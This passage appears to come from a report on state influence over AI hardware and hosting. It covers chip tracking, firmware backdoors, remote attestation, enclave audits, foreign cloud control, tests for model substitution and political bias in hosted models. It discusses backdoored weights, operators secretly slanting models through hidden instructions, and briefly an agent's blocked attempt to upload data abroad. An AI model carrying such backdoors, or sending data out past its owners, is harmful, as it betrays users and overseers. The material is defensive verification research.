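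In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100. Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

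### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a version of the Chip Security Act, and in mid-November the Senate was still considering whether to add it to the annual defence bill. An August 2025 text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would give the government up to a year after enactment to start requiring location checks before export. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

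In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the software estimates location from server data and communication delays. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, outside the United States. They will use it to verify where their chips are when the Commerce Department audits them. The software covers more than 100,000 chips. Mollman's (2026) *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* reports that on 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

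This is a change from 2025, when Nvidia defended monitoring software as optional and under the user's control. A neocloud still knows that the software is there, but it can't refuse it without losing its good standing with Nvidia. The change doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial of backdoors, because software that the customer knowingly installs is not a backdoor.

Nvidia has announced this feature, so it is not hidden state influence either, but a disclosed feature can still give a government control. Officials can use a location-reporting tool to track a chip, and if the chip needs a licence to start, they can block it by declining to renew the licence. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that the draft Chip Security Act avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that disable a chip "without due process". Foster's licensing plan goes further. It was therefore reasonable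 for Beijing to worry that some American lawmakers wanted chips that could be shut down remotely, but that worry is not evidence that the H20 already could be.

The same reasoning applies to accelerators from Chinese companies such as Huawei. If Beijing announced a location check for exported Chinese chips, a foreign buyer would have as much reason to ask who could later turn it into an off switch. In both cases, the buyer should ask what the feature can do today, who can change it with an update, and whether the chip keeps working if it loses contact with the maker.

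### Supermicro and the missing chip

An older accusation in the opposite direction remains unresolved after eight years. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek's "The Big Hack" reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to motherboards made for the American server company Supermicro. According to the article, the chips could reach the management controller, giving attackers access to the whole server. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources and wrote that almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon.

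Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. Supermicro hired outside investigators, who tested a sample of its motherboards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second article in 2021, citing more sources. Nobody has publicly produced a motherboard with one of the chips on it.

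A specimen would change the argument because several laboratories could compare the board with Supermicro's drawings, trace the extra chip's connections and read any code stored on it. These tests would establish what the board was made of and perhaps what the extra chip could do, but not who had put it there.

Without a specimen, outsiders have to decide whether to believe anonymous sources or companies with a lot to lose. Supermicro's tests can't settle the matter, because an attacker who targeted certain customers would have left most boards alone. The lack of a specimen still counts against the story. If almost 30 companies had affected servers, at least one board would probably have surfaced by now, although an intelligence agency might keep one secret.

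Chinese laboratories don't have this difficulty with the H20, because Nvidia sold large numbers of these chips in China. They could watch a chip's network traffic, analyse its firmware and report any unexplained attempt to contact an outside server. Finding such an attempt would be strong evidence for the regulator's claim if others could repeat the result. Finding none would be weaker evidence for Nvidia, because a dormant function might send nothing until it received a command, and the chip's circuits are too fine for the published inspection methods.

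### When the maker signs the hidden function

Suppose a government uses its legal powers to make a chip company add a hidden function to a firmware update. The company signs the update with its real key. Secure boot accepts it because the signature is valid and the version number is newer. Caliptra records the correct hash of the firmware. An inspector who photographs the chip finds nothing wrong, because the circuits haven't changed.

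An independent review has the best chance of catching the update. If a customer installs only firmware whose hash appears in a signed review, the company has to get the hidden function past the reviewer or persuade the customer to accept an unreviewed version. Customers could also compare hashes with each other, which would reveal a special version sent to one foreign data centre, much as an extra entry in a public signing log would reveal a special version of a model. The order might still succeed if the company sent everyone the same update and convincingly disguised the function as an ordinary mistake.

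Refusing all updates is a poor alternative, because most of them fix flaws that criminals could use. A customer could delay an update for a few weeks to let others examine it, but would stay exposed to known flaws in the meantime.

The refund firm can't do any of this, because the cloud company decides which firmware runs on the accelerators the firm rents. The firm would need the machine itself to report what it is running, in a form the cloud company could not forge.

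## Remote attestation of the machines that train and run models

In remote attestation, a machine sends a distant customer a signed report of its hardware and the software it is running. A company that runs its model in the cloud could use these reports to check that the provider had loaded the right weights and no extra software that could read or change them. This works fairly well against a dishonest administrator at the cloud provider. It is weaker against someone who can physically open the server, and it offers little protection from a government that controls the chipmaker, because anyone with the chipmaker's keys could forge the reports.

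### From measurement to key

The process usually works like this:

1. The processor hashes the customer's software as it loads. Engineers call the hash a measurement.
2. The customer sends a random number. The processor returns a report with that number, the measurement, its own model and firmware version, and a public key created inside the protected part of the machine. It signs the report with a key that depends on secrets fixed in the chip.
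3. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the value that the right software should produce.
4. If everything matches, the customer uses the public key to send the password for its encrypted weights or data. Only the protected software can read it.

The random number stops an attacker from sending an old report recorded on an honest machine. Starting a server involves many pieces of software, so the machine can combine their hashes into one running value, where H is the hash formula:

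new value = H(old value followed by H(next piece)).

Changing, adding or reordering a piece changes every later value.

An accurate report would be of little use if the operator could alter the software immediately afterwards. On an ordinary cloud server, the program that divides the machine among customers can read and change everything in memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are designed to prevent this. They encrypt the memory of a customer's virtual machine with a key that the operator's software can't obtain. The industry calls this confidential computing, and the protected area an enclave.

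### Adding the accelerator

The processor's report doesn't cover the accelerator, which needs a separate report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's system, explains that each chip contains a secret fixed in its hardware. The chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs its reports, so altered firmware should lead to a different key. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates and asks an online Nvidia service whether any has been revoked.

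The processor's and accelerator's reports have to be linked, or an operator could pair a protected processor with an unprotected accelerator. One way is for software inside the enclave to request the accelerator's report, verify it, and only then send the accelerator weights or prompts over an encrypted connection. The processor has already measured this software, so a customer who accepts the processor's report can infer that the accelerator passed too. However, someone who can forge the processor's report could run checking software that accepts any accelerator. Customers can also verify both reports themselves.

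The same machines could attest to training. An enclave would hash the dataset, the training program and the starting weights, run the training, and sign a statement linking those hashes to the finished weights. A buyer would have to trust the hardware instead of replaying any of the run.

### One request to Apple's cloud

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's original account of the design, describes the path of a request:

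1. A load balancer, which doesn't know who the user is, offers the phone a small set of servers.
2. The phone checks each server's certificate and report. It accepts only servers whose measurements match a software release in a public log.
3. The phone encrypts the prompt for those servers and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
4. A server decrypts the prompt, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

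Like Sigstore's log of signed models, Apple's log of software releases makes it harder for a government to order a special version in secret, because Apple can't remove an entry without being detected. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so an altered version could be in use for weeks before any outsider could examine it.

The random-looking choice of servers protects individuals. If a phone encrypts a request for k of N servers, chosen without knowing the user, one compromised server can decrypt that request with a probability of

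k ÷ N.

With invented values of 20 and 10,000, the result is 0.2%. A state that wanted to read or slant the answers a particular journalist receives would have to compromise much of the system, which someone would be more likely to notice.

In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the new servers combine Intel's TDX, Nvidia's confidential computing and Google's Titan security chip. Apple records all the hardware in a ledger that allows entries to be added but not removed. For components that could leak user data, its checks rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple was phasing in the full protections over the summer. It still runs the original service on its own chips, according to InfoQ (2026).

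### What the protection costs

Encryption slows the traffic between chips but barely affects the accelerator's arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the cost on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators. They ran each workload with and without protection on the same machine:

| Workload | Loss of speed |
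|---|---|
| One accelerator, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| One accelerator, adapted software | Typically about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Eight accelerators, replies of 2,048 tokens | About 3% to 4% |
| Eight accelerators, replies of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10% to 13% |

Much of the avoidable cost comes from the way the processor sends work to the accelerator. Each instruction crosses an encrypted channel, so

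extra time per step ≈ number of instructions sent × 12 microseconds.

In one test, about 185 instructions per step added 2.28 milliseconds, or about 12 microseconds each, to a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds, which cut output by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the instructions once and replaying them with a single command. Asad and Grunseid write that their formula predicted the added time "to the submission", but in their artificial benchmark 181 instructions added 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds each. The 12-microsecond figure is better treated as a minimum, as they advise elsewhere in the paper.

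Asad and Grunseid's headline overhead of 1% to 3% applies to well-configured systems that write long replies. A refund agent's replies are probably short, so its overhead on eight accelerators might be closer to 14%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the overhead looks low, but they also published the unfavourable results.

Even the 13% slowdown for training is small next to the fivefold slowdown that Gensyn reported for exactly repeatable training. But attestation gives a weaker guarantee because it requires trusting the chipmaker, whereas anyone can check Gensyn's training by replaying its steps.

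### Audits that keep both sides' secrets

Developers don't want to hand their weights to an auditor, and auditors don't want to reveal test questions that a developer could train on. An enclave could hold both. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol in which the developer and the auditor each verify the enclave's report, then send the enclave the model and the test in encrypted form. The enclave runs the test and publishes only a total score, signed together with hashes of the model and the test.

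When a customer uses the model after the audit, the protocol has another enclave check that the model's hash matches the audited one and sign each reply. A developer couldn't pass the audit with one model and then serve customers another. A similar signed statement could link a compressed copy to its original, so users wouldn't have to repeat the conversion.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no accelerator. It used a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary accelerator. At the paper's own prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the accelerator. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that ratio compares an ordinary processor with an accelerator. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a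 general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model.

Other trials have used protected accelerators, which removes most of this overhead. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used Nvidia's H100 and a public model in place of a secret one. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test in which both the model and the prompts were secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the auditing organisation AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or the replies.

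This is a real advance, though "frontier-class" is a generous description of the model tested, which was one of Google's lighter ones. The enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud, so Google had physical control of the machines meant to keep the test questions hidden from it. A more demanding test would use a data centre that neither side controls.

These evaluations compare a model's replies with expected answers, so they could include matched prompts about different countries. Scanning for backdoors requires access to the model's internal activations. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a prototype by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that provides this access inside an enclave while restricting what the auditor can take out. The prototype ran GLM-5.1 on eight accelerators. GLM-5.1 has about 744 billion weights, more than 50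 times as many as the largest model in Bullwinkel's scanner test.

Confidential computing slowed GLM-5.1 by 33% while the auditor's tool recorded activations, compared with 7% in normal use. The tool added more delay than the encryption. In another set of timings, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool alone and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and encryption. An auditor could probably accept this delay, because an audit doesn't have to serve millions of users. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves. Their prototype shows that an auditor can collect activations this way, but they didn't test whether a scanner would find a backdoor in such a large model.

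### What a matching measurement leaves out

A measurement identifies software but doesn't show whether it is safe, and the same is true of a digital signature. An enclave would load backdoored weights and sign an accurate report about them. An attested audit can also miss a backdoor's trigger, as any other test can.

Approved software can also contain mistakes. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* that Apple paid a researcher $150,000 for a flaw in Private Cloud Compute that let him obtain data connected with users' AI requests. The flaw was in Apple's own software, so comparing measurements would not have revealed it. Publishing the software at least lets outsiders look for such flaws, and paying for the flaws they find gives them a reason to do so.

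The customer also needs to know what code the expected measurement represents. If the code is secret, a match shows only that the machine is running the same unknown program as before. Ideally, outsiders would read the source code, build the program themselves and get the same hash. Apple publishes all the compiled programs for its service but only part of the source code, so researchers have to work out much of what the software does from the compiled code.

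The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, found that no cloud provider let customers verify every step of a confidential virtual machine's start-up. Providers supplied the first firmware to run inside the enclave, and often didn't let customers review it. Some software can also load after the initial measurement, so the measured code has to check whatever it loads next. ANSSI warns that customers can't meaningfully attest a ready-made "confidential service" that the provider controls. The refund firm should therefore ask a provider which parts of the software its attestation report covers, and whether it covers the weights and any hidden instructions added to each prompt.

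Attestation can also fail to establish which machine a client is connected to. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a client could verify a legitimate server and still end up connected to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes extending Intel's checks to the platform that hosts the enclave, and Apple's hardware ledger has a similar purpose. Both would let a customer reject a valid attestation report from a machine in the wrong place.

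### Physical possession

Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD processors, as well as Nvidia's attestation. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of what their products protect against. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position.

The exclusion matters for state influence because a cloud operator possesses every server it rents out. ANSSI advises customers who think their provider might be hostile not to rely on confidential computing, and to use a provider they trust or their own hardware in a guarded building instead. It still recommends confidential virtual machines as extra protection, since they make some attacks by administrators and other customers harder.

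Apple's design accounts for a sophisticated attacker with physical access. The company photographs components before sealing each server, fits a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when servers arrive. Apple (2026) has also published a report on its controls over server preparation. These measures make a large-scale physical attack expensive and limit what an attacker gains from one server. Apple designed them for its own data centres, and a customer who rents a few machines from a cloud company has no comparable protection.

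### When a state has power over the manufacturer

Everything so far assumes that the manufacturer is honest. Intel runs the service that issues certificates for its processors' keys, and Nvidia certifies its accelerators. A brief from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concludes that, in practice, users have to trust the hardware supplier. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, makes the same objection to Apple's original design, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

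A government that could compel the manufacturer might obtain a certificate for a key that belongs to no genuine chip. Anyone holding that key could sign a report with any measurement, including the one the customer expects. The report would pass all the customer's checks and be indistinguishable from a real one. A public software log wouldn't help, because the forged report would match a properly logged release. ANSSI notes that confidential computing is not claimed to protect against such attackers, including states that can coerce suppliers. The sources above contain no public evidence that any state has done this.

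The certificate services also let a manufacturer refuse to vouch for its chips. If a government made Nvidia revoke the certificates of a foreign company's chips, verifiers that check for revocation would stop sending keys to those chips. The refusal would be visible, but a protected model could become unusable overnight.

Relying on two manufacturers helps only if the same government can't compel both. The chance that both fail is

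P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has).

A government that has forced one company to compromise its root of trust may well be able to force a second, in which case the probability that the second is compromised, given that the first is, is close to 1. Intel, Nvidia, Google and Apple are all American. Using roots of trust from two of them could protect a user against the Chinese government or a dishonest employee at one company, but would give much less protection against the US government.

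Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit separately on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can choose which result to believe. For example, an audit of a disputed model could run on both American and Chinese chips. However, this exposes any secrets in the model or the test to both systems. If each system has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are, and could produce matching false results, is 0.05², or 0.25%. The chance that at least one is compromised, and could leak the model or the test, is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. The approach is therefore best suited to open-weight models and published tests, which are already public.

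The refund firm could keep its own decryption key and release it only to an enclave that reports the expected software and the hash of the firm's weights. If refunds were still slow, the firm could largely rule out that a cloud administrator had altered the weights remotely. The enclave could not keep the agent running, though, because whoever controls the server can always turn it off.

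## Cloud operators under foreign control

A data centre can be in one country, belong to a company in a second and have administrators in a third, and all three governments may have some legal power over it. Suppose the refund firm rents accelerators in Frankfurt from an American company whose support engineers work in India. German police can enter the building, American authorities can make demands of the owner, and Indian authorities can put pressure on the engineers. The firm could truthfully tell its customers that the agent runs in Europe, but they would not learn from this who owns or administers the machines.

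A data center's location matters most for seizing its equipment or cutting its power. Its ownership determines whose managers set company policy and whom a government can order to change it. Its administrators can log in and alter software, often from another continent. The law that applies depends on the location, the owners and the administrators, and a company may have to obey one government's order even if another government forbids it.

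### What an operator could do

The operator of a hosted model has four main ways to affect the model or its users:

| Action | What the customer might notice |
|---|---|
| Read prompts and replies | Probably nothing |
| Replace the model | Different answers, if the customer tests for them |
| Change the hidden instructions sent with each prompt | Different answers, perhaps only on some topics |
| Withdraw the service | The loss of service, immediately |

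Customers already fail to notice some of these changes when the only motive is money. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten commercial gateways, companies that pass customers' requests to models from several developers. They found undisclosed model substitutions, lost conversation history and charges that differed from the announced prices. To test memory, they stated a preference early in a 25-turn conversation, changed it midway and asked about it at the end. If a gateway dropped the early messages of a long complaint, an AI refund agent might turn a customer down because it no longer had the customer's evidence.

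### American defence systems maintained from China

ProPublica revealed in 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain sensitive computer systems of the US Defense Department. The department allows only American citizens with security clearances to access its most sensitive data, so Microsoft assigned Americans with clearances, known as digital escorts, to supervise the foreign engineers. ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the technical expertise to police this work.

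Microsoft said it had told the government about the arrangement, but the security plan ProPublica obtained did not mention the company's operations in China or any foreign engineers. Pentagon officials failed to notice the practice under three presidents, according to ProPublica. Microsoft also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used similar escorts in another of its government clouds.

Microsoft then stopped using China-based engineers for the department's systems, but declined to say whether engineers in other foreign countries would replace them. In September 2025 the department banned its technology vendors from using staff in China on its systems and required them to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

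ProPublica's reporting shows that people within reach of Chinese law had an opportunity to spy on or sabotage these systems, but it does not establish that any of them did. The new record-keeping rule may be more useful than the ban, because it covers foreign engineers in any country.

### French data and American law

The concern in France was ownership. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. Heise's *Not sovereign* reports that he was asked about data Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body for French schools and town halls. PPC Land reports that Carniaux could not guarantee that this data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. According to ActuIA, the company's representatives said, "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

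Microsoft also said it would challenge an American demand for European data, according to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*. A challenge may prevent some disclosures, but the company has to comply if it loses. A Chinese cloud company would be in the same position if Beijing made a lawful demand, and a French one could not honestly promise American customers that it would defy a French court. Carniaux's testimony covered access to data but not changes to a hosted model's output.

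### Staffing reviews, keys and logs

A customer can start by reviewing who owns the operator, where its staff work and which subcontractors can log in. In the escort case, a reviewer who relied on Microsoft's security plan would have missed the engineers in China, so it is better to ask for login records showing where each administrator connected from.

Customer-held encryption keys protect stored data much better than data in use. If the refund firm encrypts its old tickets and keeps the key on its own premises, an operator under orders can hand over only unreadable files. But the agent has to read a ticket to answer it, so the text must first be decrypted on the operator's machine. BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle* describes a Microsoft service for Europe that promises European staff and encryption under the customer's full control. A customer considering it for AI should ask who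 can read a prompt while the model is processing it. An enclave could protect the prompt then, but only if the customer can trust the chipmaker.

Access logs record who connected, when, and what they did. They are most useful if the operator can't edit them, for example because each entry goes straight to a server that the customer controls. Someone also has to understand the entries. Otherwise the logs would repeat the problem with the escorts, although the customer could call in an expert later.

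### The European Commission's sovereignty levels

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) combines many of these questions into a procedure for public buyers. It assesses a cloud service on eight objectives, including ownership, law, data and AI, operations and the supply chain. For each objective, the buyer assigns one of five levels:

| Level | Who controls the service | Position of EU law |
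|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Only parties outside the EU | Does not govern the service |
| SEAL-1 | Only parties outside the EU | Applies formally, but is hard to enforce |
| SEAL-2 | Parties outside the EU, indirectly | Enforceable |
| SEAL-3 | Parties outside the EU, marginally | Enforceable |
| SEAL-4 | Entirely the EU | The only law that applies |

The buyer rejects any bid that falls below the minimum level for an objective. It then ranks the remaining bids partly by a score:

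score = Σ (points earned for an objective ÷ maximum points) × weight of the objective.

The supply chain has the largest weight, 20%, while law and "data and AI" have 10% each. A provider with no points for law and full marks elsewhere would still score 90%, so the minimum levels are essential. The Commission says it gave law a low weight because other parts of the tender already cover it.

Several criteria correspond to the operator's powers listed earlier. Buyers have to consider whether only the customer controls access to encrypted data, whether the customer can see who accessed it, and whether the provider could keep running if ordered to suspend the service. The framework names the American CLOUD Act and China's Cybersecurity Law as examples of foreign laws to consider.

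In April 2026 the European Commission used the framework, which has 48 scoring criteria, to award a €180 million contract to four providers, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). The assessment relies on the bidders' answers, their supporting documents and public information, so it could miss an omission like the one in Microsoft's plan. The framework also assesses how far AI models were developed and trained under EU control, but it doesn't test how they behave.

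"Sovereignty" here means control by the EU. For an American or Chinese customer, a SEAL-4 cloud would be entirely under foreign control. They could use the same criteria with the countries changed, and would have good reason to give a European provider a lower score.

### Testing which model is answering

None of these reviews can confirm that a service runs the model it advertises. Asking the model doesn't help, because the operator can give it a false name in hidden instructions. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that such instructions made three models much less likely to identify themselves correctly. They also trained programs to tell a model's text from that of its quantized copies, but the programs did no better than guessing.

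A statistical test compares many answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy of the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a measure of the difference between two collections of text:

difference = average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the reference answers − 2 × average similarity between the two.

In the simplest version, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they have the same token. If both collections come from the same model, the measured difference between them should be close to zero. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the collections many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

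With about ten answers per prompt, this test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across various kinds of alteration. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. The test doesn't show whether a service has compressed the model, fine-tuned it or added a watermark, and most possible reasons for a difference don't involve a government.

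An operator who recognises a test can send its prompts to the claimed model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a test that needs only one answer to each prompt, so that it can look like ordinary traffic. The test ranks the service's answer among answers that the auditor generates with the claimed model. If the service runs the claimed model, every rank should be equally likely.

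#### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers also choose different settings, and a test that ignores this may accuse them unfairly. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for such choices. The auditor sends the service a few hundred ordinary prompts, then uses a local copy of the claimed model to calculate how improbable each answer is. The measure is surprisal, which is higher for less probable tokens:

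z = (surprisal of the answer − surprisal expected from the model) ÷ standard deviation expected from the model.

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, shifts the scores of all the answers together, so the auditor finds the temperature at which the scores balance out around zero and counts the answers that still score above 3. A substitute model tends to produce more of these high-scoring answers because it sometimes uses words that the claimed model would almost never choose. To decide how many are suspicious, the auditor counts how many the claimed model produces under each of 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For long answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, more than five out of 200 counted as suspicious.

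Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 services that they considered honest, and it wrongly flagged none of them in more than 6.9% of tests. They then built artificial cases in which another model supplied 10% of the answers. With 200 requests, the detection rates were:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
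| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B, a relative | 89% | 100% |

An audit costs less than $0.16 in service charges and also needs a few minutes of accelerator time. When Mei and colleagues set the thresholds of the earlier tests by Gao's and Zhu's teams to allow for the same honest settings, those tests detected none of the 10% substitutions involving the main substitutes in short answers. Mei and colleagues designed a competing test and used adapted versions of the earlier ones, so their comparison may understate how well the earlier tests can work.

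In 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones, the method also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt. This is promising for audits of state influence, because slanting a model with added instructions is much cheaper than retraining it. But this was only one service, and a flag doesn't show what the added instructions contain or whether the operator changed the model instead.

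A government would probably want a subtler change than any in these experiments. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, and a copy of the current release altered to give slightly different political answers could be even closer to the original. An operator could also switch models only for certain subjects or customers. If the switch affected one request in 1,000, 200 random requests would miss it 82% of the time. Auditors should therefore send realistic requests from the customer's own account and include the subjects they are worried about.

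#### Resold access to closed models

Outsiders can't use Mei and colleagues' test on a closed model because it requires the claimed model's weights, but they can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* for three unofficial resellers, which offer models in countries where the developers don't sell them. They put a fixed set of questions to 24 of the resellers' services and compared the answers with a database of known models. Eleven services (45.83%) matched the wrong model.

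In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged the correct model 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. At that false-positive rate, fewer than one of the 24 services would fail by mistake on average. Four of the eleven mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to do that, so either the method is less accurate on real services or some resellers route requests carelessly. Zhang and colleagues say that a mismatch does not establish intent.

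Passing the test does not prove that a reseller is providing the model faithfully either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but for unknown reasons they answered only about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The comparison would also be useless if the developer had changed the model under government orders, because the official service would have the same change. A customer can run a fixed set of prompts each month and compare the answers with earlier ones, but many of the changes will come from ordinary updates.

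### Running the weights locally

An auditor can run an open-weight model without involving a cloud operator. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) is testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access or licences. The JRC's study also covers leading American and European systems. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is separately testing a couple of Chinese models.

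The JRC can repeat a test on the same weights when it runs a model on its own computers. The developer then can't see the questions, send suspicious ones to a cleaner model or update the model halfway through. ENISA, by contrast, depended on Anthropic for access to Mythos 5, an American model that outsiders can't download. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could outperform people at finding security flaws, but ENISA was only testing it in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

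The JRC's work shows that a public body can examine a foreign model without the developer's help. A Commission official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the work, so it is not a search for backdoors. ENISA and the JRC are also building a joint platform, due by the end of 2026, where sectors such as energy and finance can try AI tools on mock networks.

Moving a model to a local data centre doesn't change its learned behaviour. For *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) collected 4,409 answers to questions on subjects sensitive to Beijing, mostly from models that European organisations host or built. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, running at the French company OVHcloud, repeated Beijing's line or refused to answer about two-thirds of the time (77% in English and 44% in French). None of the hosts that Mendès France checked warned their customers about this. Cloud Temple,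 which offers Chinese models, holds a French government security label for its cloud, but the label doesn't cover the models.

European models had similar problems. The French model Mistral Medium denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but in none of ten answers in French and English. Text from China's controlled press could have caused this without any order from Beijing. Amália, a model funded by the Portuguese state, answered "no" to 26 of 36 questions about the camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the 1989 shootings. EuroLLM, the European model it was built from, never answered "no" to them. Amália's developers had used DeepSeek to generate some of its safety data. That is a plausible cause, but only retraining Amália without that data would test it properly.

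Local hosting protects well against a foreign operator. If the customer's own staff run the machines, a foreign cloud company can't read the prompts, swap the model, change its instructions or switch it off. This applies equally to a Chinese company running an American open-weight model and a European one running a Chinese model. Local hosting doesn't remove the model's political positions, its tendency to write insecure code for some customers or any backdoor, because these are in the weights. The customer may also still depend on foreign chips and firmware, and an agent with internet access can send data abroad from a local server, as Qwen's blocked upload attempt showed. Local hosting also weakens security in one way, because the developer can't repair a fault in a copy it doesn't control.

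The refund firm could run the same weights on its own servers, with the same settings and instructions, and send both the cloud and local versions the same old tickets. If the unfair delays disappeared in the local version, the most likely causes would be the cloud operator's software or hidden instructions. If they remained, the firm would have to examine the supplier's weights, its own fine-tuning and the tickets.
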